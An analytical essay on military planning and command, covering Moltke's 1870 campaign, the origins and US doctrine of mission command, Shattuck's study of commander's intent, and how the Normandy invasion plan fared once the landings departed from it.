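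Moltke wrote that nothing in the original directions for the deployment needed changing, but his own narrative shows that even the deployment changed. The staff had intended the Second Army to assemble around Homburg and Neunkirchen, near the frontier. Because French forces were already gathering close by, the staff stopped its trains at the Rhine and the men marched the rest of the way. The railway plan still worked because the staff could cut it short without losing control of it.

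### From the Saar to Sedan

For the period after the deployment, Moltke had an aim, Paris, and some rules for the advance. The armies were to attack the French wherever they found them, push them north, away from the rich southern provinces, and stay close enough together to fight with superior numbers.

In early August Moltke expected the main battle on or beyond the river Saar. The Second Army would advance in the centre. The First would wait near Tholey, on the right, ready to strike the French flank, while the Third moved into Alsace and covered the left. His subordinates disrupted this plan before the French did. On 30 July Moltke told the Third Army to advance, but its headquarters wanted to wait for its wagons and another corps, and it crossed the frontier only on 4 August. Troops of Steinmetz's First Army had meanwhile spread into villages on the Second Army's route. When Steinmetz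 had to vacate the villages, he took his whole army towards Saarlouis and Saarbrücken, which Moltke had not intended, and by 6 August his columns were crossing those of the Second Army.

That day one of Steinmetz's divisional commanders, Georg von Kameke, saw French troops on the heights of Spicheren. He took them for a rearguard and attacked with the one brigade he had at hand, but they were an entire corps in a very strong position. Other Prussian generals heard the guns and hurried towards them, some without orders, and by evening the French commander had withdrawn. Three more French corps stood between nine and nineteen miles away, and Moltke thought the Emperor could have sent at least four divisions, but no effective help came.

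The Third Army fought a larger battle the same day, at Wörth, without planning to. The Crown Prince had meant to rest his men, but during the morning a brigade commander seized a river crossing and the artillery joined in. The staff had told a Bavarian corps to attack if it heard gunfire from Wörth, so it attacked, and the neighbouring Prussian corps felt obliged to support it. The Crown Prince then sent word to avoid a battle. The Bavarians obeyed and pulled back, but General von Kirchbach judged that his corps was too heavily engaged to withdraw and fought on. The Germans won but lost more than 10,000 men. Because nobody had expected a fight, their cavalry was still in quarters to the rear, and the French had a long head start when the pursuit began.

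Clausewitz would have recognised all of this as friction, and much of it came from the Prussians' own initiative. The habit of marching to the sound of the guns rescued Kameke, but another officer had put him in danger by acting alone. The Prussians also won too early, pushing the French back before Moltke could bring his armies together against them. They survived their mistakes partly because the rule about staying close together kept more corps within a day's march. That rule did not depend on where the enemy turned up, and it outlasted the plan for the Saar.

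After two more big battles near Metz, on 16 and 18 August, Moltke's forces trapped the main French army, under Marshal Bazaine, in the fortress there. Moltke left Frederick Charles to besiege it and sent the rest of his forces west towards Châlons and Paris. Marshal MacMahon, who had gathered a new army at Châlons, marched north-east to rescue Bazaine instead of covering Paris. On 25 August, while reports of this move were still uncertain, Moltke drew up march tables for a turn to the north, and over the next days his armies wheeled right. They caught MacMahon's troops at Beaumont on the 30th and surrounded them at Sedan on 1 September. Napoleon III surrendered with about 100,000 men.

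No one had planned the battle of Sedan before the war. Moltke's history can easily give the impression that he had, because the town lies in the north, where he says he always meant to drive the French. His nephew, who introduced the book, admitted that Moltke had "marshalled results so as to agree as a whole with the plan of campaign". The book is probably reliable on the sequence of events and less so on how much Moltke foresaw.

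Sedan did not end the war either. A new government took over in Paris and fought on. Moltke had planned from the start to reach the enemy's capital, and the Germans surrounded it on 19 September, two months into the war. The French refusal to stop fighting prolonged the war by another four months, until the armistice at the end of January.

### Planning, errors, weapons and luck

In *The Brain of an Army*, Wilkinson called the generalship of both wars "Moltke's, and Moltke's alone". Lord Roberts, then commander-in-chief in India, disagreed with the lesson his countrymen were drawing from it. In a letter that Wilkinson printed, he argued that the Prussian system had succeeded "under exceptional circumstances" and with an exceptional man in charge. He thought a serious reverse, or an abler and more stubborn subordinate, might have produced a very different result. His objection is a good one,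 because we can't tell from two victories under one chief whether the method or the man produced them. Later German chiefs had the same kind of staff, and their much more detailed plan of 1914 failed in France.

Other writers give more weight to the losers' mistakes. Geoffrey Wawro, whose 1996 history of the Austro-Prussian war Kelley also uses, blames Benedek heavily for failing to strike the Prussians while they were divided. In 1870 the French left one corps to fight alone at Spicheren and later marched their last field army into a trap. Ohls also credits Bismarck, who kept the other great powers out of the war of 1866, secured Italy as an ally, and made peace while Moltke still wanted to destroy what remained of the Austrian army.

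Weapons also mattered in both wars. In 1866 the Prussian infantry had a breech-loading rifle that fired several times as fast as the Austrian muzzle-loader, while Austria had the better artillery. By 1870 the French rifle easily outranged the Prussian one, and Prussia relied on its artillery. At Wörth the Prussians had 108 guns in action by ten in the morning, and artillery fire later broke up a French counter-attack. Choosing and buying such weapons is preparation but not campaign planning, since an army could have had them without Moltke's tables.

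The case for planning is therefore strongest for the deployment of 1870, when Prussia's tables worked and France's lack of them did visible damage within a fortnight. It is weaker for 1866, when political delay wasted most of Prussia's lead. For the battles themselves, the evidence mostly shows that trained staffs reacted quickly and that slow or passive opponents gave them time to do so. Neither war showed how the Prussian staff would have coped after losing a great battle. At a dinner in Berlin after the victory over Austria, Moltke accepted praise on the army's behalf but said it had not yet faced the severest trial, which was to hold out after a defeat.

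## How does stating the purpose of an order help when the plan no longer fits?

In 1870 Prussian generals who acted without orders rescued some fights and started others that Moltke did not want. An army can make such initiative more likely to help by telling its officers an operation's purpose, so that an officer who has to abandon his orders still works towards the same result. German soldiers came to call this way of commanding *Auftragstaktik*, from *Auftrag*, a task or mission. A superior gives a subordinate an objective, the reason for it and the means to reach it, and lets him choose the method. English-speaking armies call their version mission command.

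Stating the purpose also makes up for a weakness of planning. The people who study a problem keep what they learn about it, and most of those who carry out the plan took no part in the study. A sentence about purpose can give them some of that knowledge, provided they understand the sentence.

### From Jena to the drill regulations

The US Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) traces the idea to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena (which it misdates to 1809). The reformers saw that a commander on the spot often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond better if he had the authority to decide. On this account, Prussian officers debated the idea for decades and tried it out in the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870 before the army wrote it into its drill regulations of 1888. The manual counts Moltke among the reformers,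 although he was a small child at the time of Jena.

The historian Stephan Leistenschneider puts the origin half a century later, in the reforms that began when the future King William became regent of Prussia in 1858. A cabinet order of 16 December that year warned superiors against intervening too early, and officers later called it the "Magna Charta of Independence". The two dates may be compatible, since the reforms after Jena gave Prussia educated staff officers and the 1858 order gave officers more room to use their judgement.

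Moltke thought the advantage a commander expects from constant intervention was "largely illusory", because the commander takes over work that belongs to others and ends up with more than he can do.

The regulations of 1888 did not end the debate. Critics such as Wilhelm von Scherff feared that so much latitude would break up infantry attacks, which were already complicated, and a rival school wanted standard procedures for everyone. The word *Auftragstaktik* appeared in print only in the 1890s, two decades after the victories people now credit to it. According to Leistenschneider, its supporters won the argument only after the Germans had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, and the drill regulations of 1906 reflect their success.

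American officers had some of the same ideas by 1905, when the US Army's field regulations advised commanders to stress the object of an order and "leave open the means to be employed". War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) recounts that after the Second World War, generals including William DePuy and Donn Starry took as their model the German forces that had fought outnumbered on the Eastern Front. The Army had centralised many decisions during the 1970s, but the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 strengthened the case for trusting the commander on the scene. The Army's main operations manual first included commander's intent in 1982. The British, Canadian and Australian armies adopted mission command in the 1990s and later.

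### The American definition

The US Army defines mission command as one approach to command and control, which is a commander's exercise of authority over his forces. Under this approach, commanders let subordinates make decisions and act on them as far as the situation allows. The Army reasons that no plan can cover every possibility, and that no one person has enough knowledge or time to make every important decision in a battle.

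Commander's intent is a "clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the situation the commander wants when it ends. It should let subordinates work towards that result without further orders, "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Commanders are supposed to write it themselves and keep it to a short paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember.

The manual gives seven principles:

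- Competence: everyone knows his job, and a commander delegates more to people who have proved that they do.
- Mutual trust: subordinates expect their commander to back sound decisions, and he expects them to make them.
- Shared understanding: they see the situation and its problems in broadly the same way.
- Commander's intent.
- Mission orders: orders that give the result to achieve and leave out how to achieve it.
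- Disciplined initiative: subordinates follow their orders until the orders no longer suit the situation, and then act within the intent.
- Risk acceptance: commanders take reasonable risks and do not wait for perfect information.

A subordinate who has time should report the new situation and propose what to do about it. If he cannot reach his commander, or would miss an opportunity by waiting to, he must depart from his orders. If he is unsure whether to ask or act, he should act, as long as the intent allows it.

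No newer edition appears to have replaced the manual. In March 2025, War on the Rocks listed the same seven principles when giving the Army's definition. A year later, the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team's *ARCH CDA CANON ADP CROSSWALK* (2026), an unofficial draft list from the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa, still listed the 31 July 2019 edition.

### One order, written two ways

Suppose a battalion is to attack the town of Arden at six in the morning. Arden lies on the west bank of a river, and a railway runs between the town and the water. The enemy keeps a reserve with armoured vehicles at Corley, on the east bank, which can reach Arden only by a road bridge. South of the town is an old stone bridge, and across it a hill overlooks the road from Corley. The battalion commander sends a captain with one company to deal with the reserve. The order might give him detailed instructions:

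> Leave camp at 0200 by the mill road. Cross the river by the stone bridge at 0330. Occupy the hill on the far side by 0430 and dig in facing the road. Lay mines across the road below the hill. Stay until noon.

Or it might give him a task, a purpose and limits:

> Keep the enemy at Corley from reaching Arden between 0500 and noon, so that the battalion can take the town without fighting them as well. I expect you to use the hill across the stone bridge. From 0545 stay east of the railway, because our artillery will be firing on everything west of it. Do not blow up the road bridge, because the brigade needs it tomorrow. You have an engineer section with mines.

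At half past three the company finds the stone bridge lying in the river.

Every later line of the detailed order depended on crossing it. If the captain's radio works, he can ask for new instructions, but the battalion commander must then choose a position from a map, in the dark, for ground the captain is standing on, while preparing his own attack. If the radio fails, the captain has to guess why the commander wanted the hill. He may well guess right, but the commander could also have wanted it as an observation post or a starting point for an advance on Corley, and then the captain ought to look for a ford, even if he arrives hours late. Even if he correctly guesses that he is there to stop the reserve, he may blow up the road bridge, which would be sensible given what he knows but would wreck the brigade's plans for the next day.

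Knowing the purpose, the captain can see that the enemy has to cross the river too. He marches up the west bank and covers the road bridge from the near side, with mines on the approach. This position is worse than the hill because he will have less warning and the defenders of Arden will be behind him. But it still serves the purpose, and the strip between the railway and the river is safe from his own side's shells. He tries to report the change, and he warns the neighbouring companies, who might otherwise mistake his men for the enemy when they come through the town.

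Knowing the purpose would also help if things went unexpectedly well. If the reserve drives off in the other direction at five o'clock, a captain who knows the purpose can report that his company is free for something else, whereas one with only the detailed order would have to stay on the hill until noon.

The reasons given for the limits also help, because each one states a planning assumption and the captain can tell when it has failed. If the battalion commander cancels the artillery, the captain knows that the limit on crossing the railway no longer applies.

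An invented example can be designed to support the argument, and this one includes a second way to stop the reserve. If there were no second way, the captain would mainly learn from the purpose how serious his news was and that the battalion commander needed it before attacking. The second order also requires more of the captain, who must pick a position and place mines at night without instructions.

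### Shattuck's experiment

Stating the purpose of an order works only if subordinates understand that purpose as their commander meant it. In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who later taught at West Point, tested this with four active-duty battalions: two tank battalions, one mechanised infantry battalion and one cavalry squadron.

Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counter-attack. He and his staff had a week to write a battalion order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to him. They thought the exercise was practice in writing orders. Shattuck then gave each of them two reports of unexpected events. In one, something blocked the company's task, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company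 had finished its task easily and its commander had to decide what to do next. Shattuck designed both reports so that the written intent held enough information to guide the response.

Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders first said what they expected, then judged their subordinates' answers. They accepted 17 of the 32, or 53 per cent. Shattuck thought six of the 17 should not count. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and arrived at the expected answer by accident. In the other three, his decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's, who accepted it because he was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 per cent of the 32 episodes.

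The figure of about a third is therefore correct, but it is the strictest possible count. Mission command lets a subordinate choose a different method if it serves the purpose, so the three decisions that battalion commanders accepted despite the differences arguably count as successes. Counting them and excluding only the three accidents gives 14 of 32, or 44 per cent. The sample is also small. Even if all 32 episodes were independent, a result of 34 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of about 20 to 52 per cent, and episodes from the same battalion are not independent.

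The company commanders who matched their superior's intent usually began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the written intent and saw that they would have to coordinate with their neighbours. The others generally did not refer to the intent. One wanted to move his company when there was no time to do so, and the enemy would have attacked its flank. Some wouldn't act without more information, or kept to their assigned task after an event in a neighbouring unit's area had put the whole battalion's aim at risk. In some cases the company commander and his superior disagreed about what a standard term, such as "delay", meant.

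Shattuck had no comparison group of company commanders who received detailed instructions and no intent, so his results can't show whether stating the intent helped. He did find that officers often didn't use an adequate statement, even though they faced no danger and had spent a week on their own orders. Company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commanders did not do noticeably better, though their time together ranged from a week to 21 months. With sixteen officers this is weak evidence, but spending time together may not be enough to teach people how their commander thinks.

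Some statements of intent are also poor. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97, which ran from 21 to 484 words. Shattuck quotes a long one from a brigade commander on exercise in California, most of which told each unit how to do its part. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify a task, he replied with some irritation that if the unit failed, another would not be able to get through. His reply was probably the better statement, because it told the battalion commander who was depending on him.

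Commanders often check that a subordinate understands the purpose of an order by having him explain his plan. In April 1864 General Ulysses S. Grant wrote to Sherman that he would not lay down a plan of campaign for him, only "the work it is desirable to have done", and asked for Sherman's own plan. Sherman sent it within a week. He added that he would keep the Confederate army in front of him too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, which showed that he understood how his campaign served the rest of the war.

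But Shattuck's company commanders had also briefed their plans back, and many still went wrong, since a plan mostly covers what happens if events go as expected. His remedy was to rehearse unexpected events. Another officer writes a few reports in which the task has become impossible or unnecessary. The commander and his subordinates separately reason aloud about the reports on video, then watch the recordings together to see where their thinking differs. The exercise requires a camera and a few hours.

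### Sicily, 1943

Subordinates probably find a purpose easiest to apply when almost any local action serves it. The US Army's example is the parachute assault on Sicily in July 1943. About 3,400 paratroopers were to block the defenders inland from reaching the beaches, but winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever they found nearby, cutting telephone lines, blocking roads and ambushing troops. A force with a fraction of its planned strength overcame sixteen pillboxes that controlled important roads. The most exaggerated German reports put the number of attackers at ten times the true figure.

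The manual attributes the operation's success in large part to these groups. The story doesn't fully support this, because the defenders were confused partly by the scattering, which nobody had intended. The story does show that soldiers separated from their units and planned positions can still do something useful if they know roughly what they came for. But harassing an enemy's rear needs little coordination, and a scattered force would have had much more trouble holding a particular crossroads at a set hour.

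### Doubts about the German model

Historians disagree about how far the German army practised the *Auftragstaktik* that its admirers later copied. Robert Citino describes several commanders in 1866 who departed from Moltke's intentions, including Frederick Charles, whose attack at Königgrätz nearly ended badly before the Crown Prince arrived. A general who ignores his superior's purpose is not practising *Auftragstaktik*, even if the battle turns out well. A study of the First World War suggests that trench warfare reduced the use of *Auftragstaktik* from 1917.

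The historian Marco Sigg examined three German divisions of the Second World War. He found that independent action at the tactical level was the exception, partly because better communications and the habit of leading from the front let senior officers supervise closely. Higher up, generals exceeded their orders more readily, which Sigg attributes partly to ambition, rivalry and resentment of authority. A German training document of 1944 put departures from orders at about 5 per cent.

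That last figure is less damaging than it looks. An officer who chooses his own method under a mission order isn't departing from it, so the figure is a poor measure of how much freedom orders left him. Departures are also supposed to be rare. If one order in twenty needs one, independently of the rest, an operation with twenty orders will probably need at least one, just as a plan of twenty near-certain steps will probably fail somewhere. Sigg's evidence of close supervision is the stronger objection because it concerns ordinary work, not just emergencies. It weakens the claim that mission command explains German battlefield skill, but leaves open whether the method would help an army that did practise it.

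The method also depends on trained officers, and David Stahel, a historian of the war in the east, points out that commanding from the front exposed them to danger. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the infantry brigades of the 20th Panzer Division had lost about half of their officers. An army can quickly replace them with men of the same rank, but giving those men the same training takes longer.

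### Armies that adopt the words

Eitan Shamir, who compared the American, British and Israeli armies, argues that armies can adopt the language of mission command without fully practising it, because their own cultures shape how they apply it. Shattuck made a similar complaint about the US Army's 1993 manual. The manual defined commander's intent but did not discuss trust, or how well a commander needs to know his subordinates, which the Germans had treated as the foundation. Some officers at two Army schools said that intent had two elements, while others said five.

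The seven principles of 2019 fill part of that gap, since they include trust and competence. Life in barracks may still undermine both, because an officer who needs permission for every small thing in peacetime gets little practice in acting without it. According to War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, student research there found that overly bureaucratic procedures at home bases were one of the things inhibiting mission command. General Stephen Townsend and two fellow officers made the same criticism in April 2019.

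The terminology had also become confused. After 2012 the US Army used "mission command" for a philosophy, for the staff tasks that support a commander, and for the system of people and equipment that does those tasks. The term had officially replaced "command and control" but in practice often meant the same thing, and officers came to expect different things from it. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) presents the 2019 revision as an evolution based on lessons since 2012. The revision brought back "command and control" for the general activity and kept "mission command" for the approach. Clearer terms should at least make it easier to tell whether a unit is practising mission command.

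On 30 June 2026 the Army closed its Mission Command Center of Excellence at Fort Leavenworth, which had led its work on mission command since 2010. Stenson (2026), in *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence*, reports that the centre's staff and responsibilities moved to its parent organisation, the Combined Arms Command, as part of an Army-wide reorganisation. The Army has announced no change of doctrine, and the general in charge, Jim Isenhower, said the doctrine taught at the centre "will persist".

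### Tight timing and good radios

Some tasks leave little room for initiative. The US Army lists breaching a defended obstacle, landing troops by helicopter and crossing a river as operations that may need centralised control, because several units must act together within a short time. Engineers can clear a path through a minefield only while the artillery keeps the defenders down. If they start early for a good local reason, they may walk into their own side's shells. If five units each have an independent one-in-ten chance of changing their timing, even for sensible reasons, the schedule holds only 59 per cent of the time. The Prussian railway tables were detailed orders for the same reason. A colonel who held up his train would have delayed every train behind it.

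Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956 shows the risk of leaving subordinates too much to decide. General Moshe Dayan said he could point to the Suez Canal on a map, give a unit commander 48 hours to reach it, and tell him not to ask for more men or vehicles. His brigade commanders failed to coordinate their movements, and once a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later wrote that the army's capacity for "misadventure" had been limitless.

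A commander can avoid both problems by fixing only the timings and boundaries that other units depend on. The two limits in the Arden order are examples. In a helicopter assault, the flight and landing need precise timing, but the ground fighting afterwards needs much less. The manual also calls for initiative within a tightly controlled operation if an order no longer makes sense.

Another objection is that a subordinate with good communications has less need to know the purpose, because he can simply ask. Writers in German military journals debated this between the world wars, as radio spread, and the evidence from Sigg's divisions suggests that commanders with better communications do supervise more closely. But a question still takes time to answer, and several captains may ask at once. Headquarters are also becoming easier to find and hit. DVIDS's *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post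 to Employ C2 Nodes* (2026), a video from the US military's media service, presents Army guidance on replacing large command posts with networks of smaller ones, because persistent surveillance and long-range weapons have made the large ones a liability. A captain whose headquarters is moving or under fire may get no answer and have to rely on the order he already has.

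## What did the planning for Normandy achieve once the landings departed from the plan?

Eisenhower, who later called plans worthless, led an invasion that Allied staffs had been preparing for two years. They chose the beaches in 1943, rehearsed the landings in the spring of 1944, and forecast the front's position for almost a year after the first day. Gordon Harrison, who wrote the US Army's official history of the invasion, thought that perhaps no battle in history had been planned more thoroughly. On 6 June 1944, the plan began to fail before the first soldiers landed.

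### A staff without a commander

In 1943 the British and American chiefs of staff set up a planning staff under a British general, Frederick Morgan. People called it COSSAC, after his title, Chief of Staff to the Supreme Allied Commander, though the Allies had not yet appointed one.

COSSAC's choice of beaches began with supply. The Allies meant to bring in three to five more divisions every month, and a force of that size needs major ports. In the outline plan, reproduced in *The Operation "Overlord" Plans*, COSSAC told staffs to assume that the Germans would seriously damage the ports and probably block them. The armies would therefore have to be supplied over open beaches for an extended period. Only the Pas de Calais and the coast between Caen and the Cotentin peninsula had beaches from which enough vehicles and stores could move inland, and COSSAC preferred those near Caen. Because of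 the same assumption, the Allies also built two artificial harbours, the Mulberries, in sections in Britain and towed them across the Channel.

The tactical plan was much less secure. Harrison's *Overlord Revised* explains that the chiefs of staff had limited Morgan's men and ships, and that he had no authority to demand more. After July 1943 his staff could add little of substance. General Bernard Montgomery, who was to command the assault's ground forces, objected to the plan at his first formal briefing on it, on 3 January 1944. Within days the discussion had settled on a front of about 40 miles, instead of the 25 COSSAC had proposed, with five divisions landing from the sea. Montgomery argued that a wider attack would be harder for the Germans to locate and contain, and would give the Allies more exits from the beaches and a quicker route to the port of Cherbourg.

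The change required another 47 tank landing ships, 144 tank landing craft and 72 infantry landing craft. The Allies postponed the invasion from 1 May to 1 June to gain a month's production. Montgomery also wanted to give up Anvil, a landing in southern France planned for the same time, and use its ships. The Americans refused because they expected Anvil to draw German divisions away from the north and to employ French and American troops already in the Mediterranean.

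The first plan failed five months before contact with the enemy, mainly because no commander had been there to say what he needed. Much of the work behind it survived. Harrison says COSSAC's many special studies made the revision much easier. Admiral Bertram Ramsay, the Allied naval commander, reported in a dispatch in The Gazette that a skeleton staff had worked on administration since May 1942, so preparations were far advanced before the operational plan took shape.

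Early preparation also limited the commanders' freedom to change the plan. They chose a daylight landing before the Germans had put obstacles on the beaches. Ramsay thought the obstacles would almost certainly have forced a change if the commanders had originally chosen darkness. By the time the obstacles appeared, all the training and some of the weapons depended on the decision. He called it "very fortunate" that they had chosen daylight.

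### Rehearsals and deception

From September 1943, American troops learned to assault a defended shore at a training centre at Woolacombe in Devon. The 4th and 29th Divisions, two of the three American divisions in the seaborne assault, sent all their regiments there. In late April and early May the invasion forces held full rehearsals, with the Americans landing at Slapton Sands. German torpedo boats attacked one convoy, sank two tank landing ships and damaged a third. About 700 men died, and Harrison notes that the same force lost fewer in the actual landing. The attack left the Allies with no spare tank landing ships.

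The rehearsals produced only minor technical changes. They were probably most useful for practising the dull work of bringing tens of thousands of men to the right ports, in boatloads and in the right order. About 54,000 people ran the camps and transport, including more than 4,500 newly trained cooks.

Meanwhile the Allies encouraged the Germans to expect the main attack in the Pas de Calais. On the morning of the landings, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, and several other senior officers thought Normandy was probably a diversion. In *The Build-Up and the Allied Navies*, part of his report on the campaign, Eisenhower credits the threat to the Pas de Calais, along with air attacks on German communications, for the Allies' ability to build up their forces faster than the enemy.

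### Fifteen minutes on a Sunday evening

Eisenhower had set the invasion for Monday 5 June. Harrison's *The Sixth of June* describes the meetings that changed the date. At 4:30 on Sunday morning, with many convoys already at sea, the forecasters predicted that cloud would keep the air forces from operating on Monday. Montgomery was willing to go anyway, but Eisenhower postponed the landings for a day because he thought the Allies' margin on the ground was very slim and the operation was sound only because of their air supremacy. The staff sent a prearranged signal, and the ships turned back.

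At half past nine that evening the chief forecaster, Group Captain James Stagg, reported a break in the weather that would bring barely tolerable conditions until Tuesday morning. Ramsay said they had half an hour to decide. If the American ships sailed for Tuesday and had to turn back again, they could not be ready for Wednesday, the last day for two weeks with suitable light and tides. The next possible date was 19 June, when the paratroopers would have no moon. Waiting until then also meant taking the troops off the ships, which would put secrecy and morale at risk. At a quarter to ten Eisenhower ordered the landings for Tuesday.

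Eisenhower could decide in fifteen minutes because his staff had already worked out the dates, the tides and the time the ships needed to turn round. The plan also explicitly assumed that the air forces could operate, and he used that assumption as a test when he stopped the invasion on Sunday morning and let it go ahead that evening.

He was also lucky. A four-day storm began on 19 June, the fallback date, which nobody at the Sunday meeting could have known. Eisenhower's report, in a passage reproduced by the Sons of Liberty Museum, describes its effects as serious enough "to imperil our very foothold upon the Continent". The poor weather before the landings also made the Germans less alert. Their navy cancelled its patrols, and several commanders in Normandy left for a map exercise in Rennes.

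### Scattered paratroopers

More than 13,000 American paratroopers flew to the Cotentin in 822 aircraft. Cloud and anti-aircraft fire broke up the formations. By the end of the day the 101st Airborne Division had gathered only about 2,500 of the 6,600 men it had dropped. The 82nd, farther west, controlled 40 per cent of its infantry and 10 per cent of its artillery.

The 101st's most important task was to open the way inland for the troops landing on Utah, the westernmost beach. The ground behind the beach was flooded, and the paratroopers had to seize the inland ends of the roads across it. One of these roads ended at the village of Pouppeville. The battalion responsible for taking the village had dropped in the wrong zone, and machine guns held it up on its way south. The regimental commander, who knew nothing of the battalion's movements, sent another fifty men. The division commander,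 who knew of neither group, sent about forty more, who arrived first and took the village by noon.

Three uncoordinated attempts to take Pouppeville gave the Americans more than one chance of success. They happened because every commander knew which places mattered and tried to reach them with whatever troops were at hand. Harrison thought that the scattered Americans at least had the advantage of "knowing the large things that had been planned", while isolated German units often had no idea what was happening. The parachute assault on Sicily had left some doubt about whether scattered troops could secure particular places at a particular time. Behind Utah they did so on schedule, with far fewer losses than expected.

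The 82nd had a harder day. It carried out only one of its missions as planned, the capture of Sainte-Mère-Église, where most of the regiment had landed in the right place. At la Fière, an American company fought across the causeway over the river Merderet in the early afternoon, then marched on to join its battalion instead of holding the far end. Reinforcements arrived late, in the middle of a German counter-attack, and the Americans lost the bridge. The company's officers must have known that the division wanted a crossing, but knowing the aim was evidently not enough. Someone also had to know who would hold the bridge, which was hard to tell in the hedgerows because people could rarely see that far.

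### Two landings in the wrong place

At Utah the first troops came ashore almost 2,000 yards too far south, probably because smoke hid the landmarks and a current pushed the boats. The defences there happened to be much weaker than on the intended beaches. The officers had time to look around and reorganise, and the 4th Division lost fewer than 200 men that day. The planners deserve no credit for where the boats landed, but they do for the paratroopers at the beach exits and for including Utah, which was added when Montgomery widened the front.

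At Omaha, the next beach to the east, most of the boats missed their assigned places by no more than a few hundred yards, but this did much more harm than the error at Utah. Each unit had studied only its own piece of shore, so men who landed next to it did not recognise what they saw. Heavy fire then kept neighbouring boatloads apart. A wider briefing might have helped them, but they would still have had to regroup under that fire, whereas the troops at Utah could regroup in quiet.

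By then much of the support for Omaha had failed:

- 329 heavy bombers had to aim by instruments through cloud. To avoid hitting the landing craft they released their bombs several seconds late, and all 13,000 fell inland, some of them three miles away.
- In the eastern half of the beach, crews launched 32 floating tanks about 6,000 yards out. Five reached the shore.
- Most of the artillery that was to support the advance sank on the way in.
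- Engineers blew only six gaps in the beach obstacles before the tide covered them, and could mark only one.

Planners had also expected part of one weak, overstretched division to defend the beach. The infantry instead met the much stronger 352nd Division, which had been in place for almost three months without Allied intelligence noticing.

The staff had expected to open the roads off the beach within two hours, but German strongpoints still blocked them, so small groups climbed the bluffs between the roads and attacked some of the defences from behind. Alternatives prepared in advance helped. A Ranger battalion waited offshore for news of the assault on the cliffs at Pointe du Hoc. When none came, it followed its alternative plan and landed at Omaha. General Leonard Gerow, the corps commander, sent in a reserve regiment early, and the staff had already worked out how it could take over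 another regiment's tasks. The general ashore gave one battered regiment's objectives to the next regiment to land.

Destroyers came within about 1,000 yards of the beach and fired at whatever strongpoints their crews could see. They helped engineers open the first road for vehicles late in the morning. The Navy had brought the ships for a scheduled bombardment, but having them in place let their captains use them differently. Kirkland, a retired US Navy captain, writes that no phase of the action at Omaha "followed the prepared script". By nightfall the corps had lost about 2,000 men, and its main foothold was at most a mile and a half deep, compared with the five or six miles planned.

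### Caen and the hedgerows

The British and Canadians got farther inland, but the British 3rd Division stopped about two miles short of Caen, which it was supposed to capture that day. Another British division halted outside Bayeux, although it faced very little opposition. Congestion on the beach had delayed its follow-up brigades by two hours, and its commander feared that he could not take the town and organise a defence before dark. Caen opened the way to good tank country and the road to Paris, so the Germans sent most of their first reinforcements there. The Allies did not take the city until July. None of the five benefits of planning got the Allies into Caen on time, but the men and supplies still arriving behind them let them keep attacking.

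West of Caen the armies fought among hedgerows, earth banks about four feet high topped with thick bushes and even trees. The hedgerows enclosed fields mostly smaller than a football pitch, and a few Germans with machine guns could force a separate battle for each one. Artillery observers could usually see no farther than the next hedge. Harrison calls the hedgerows the American soldiers' greatest preoccupation for the next two months.

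The planning had not prepared troops to fight among the hedged fields. The instructors at Woolacombe taught men to cross a beach and attack fortifications, and the two major rehearsals were practice landings. Troops learned to fight in the fields by what Harrison calls "the trial and error of battle". The hedges also slowed German counter-attacks, and the steady flow of supplies enabled the Americans to hold their ground while they learned.

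The 9th Infantry Division advanced quickly through this terrain. It reached Utah on 10 June, attacked through another division on the 14th, and seized crossings over the river Douve on the 16th. Two days later it reached the west coast of the Cotentin, cutting the peninsula in two. It then turned north and began the attack on Cherbourg on the 19th. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, an Army paper on division staffs in large-scale combat, attributes this speed partly to long combat experience and partly to the staff's habit of planning the next operation while the current one was under way. He quotes current doctrine that the test of a plan is whether it "facilitates effective action in the face of unforeseen events".

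Harrell writes for today's staffs and describes how the division's planners would have divided the work under today's organisation, not how they divided it in 1944. Still, the dates he gives are hard to explain unless the division was planning during the battle. A division can't turn ninety degrees and attack a day later unless somebody has already worked out which roads each regiment will use.

### The ports

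Cherbourg fell on 27 June, but the Germans had wrecked the harbour so thoroughly that it handled little cargo before August. COSSAC had assumed the year before that this would happen. The planners had not allowed for the loss of the American Mulberry at Omaha, which the June storm destroyed.

The British Mulberry at Arromanches survived. *Port Arromanches* (2019) gives official figures showing that it handled an average of 6,765 tons a day from 20 June to 1 September, when planners had expected 6,000. Those dates favour the harbour, since the same source gives a total of 628,000 tons from 10 June to 31 October, or about 4,400 tons a day. The need for the harbour may have fallen, though, as other ports opened. The harbour handled 35 per cent of British stores, so most came in some other way.

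Without a Mulberry artificial harbour, the Americans unloaded an average of 10,000 tons a day at Omaha up to the end of September and 5,000 at Utah, much of it straight onto the sand. Montgomery had suspected in January that the artificial harbours might not be worth much. The American figures suggest that the Allies could have managed with less harbour than they built, though nobody could have counted on that beforehand. The assumption that the ports would be useless proved more valuable than the artificial harbours, because it led the Allies to bring the boats, vehicles and engineers they needed to unload on beaches.

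### A forecast wrong in both directions

To work out how many trucks, depots and railway troops they would need, planners drew lines on the map that showed where the front should be on a given day. D+90, for example, was 4 September, 90 days after the landings on 6 June. They expected the Germans to stand at one river after another and the Allies to advance fairly steadily. Ruppenthal (1959), in *The Tyranny of Logistics*, part of the US Army's official history of supply in the campaign, compares the planned dates with the actual advance.

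| Line | Forecast | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American line forecast for D+20 | D+20 | D+49 | 29 days late |
| River Seine | D+90 | D+79 | 11 days early |
| Paris | D+135 | D+80 | 55 days early |
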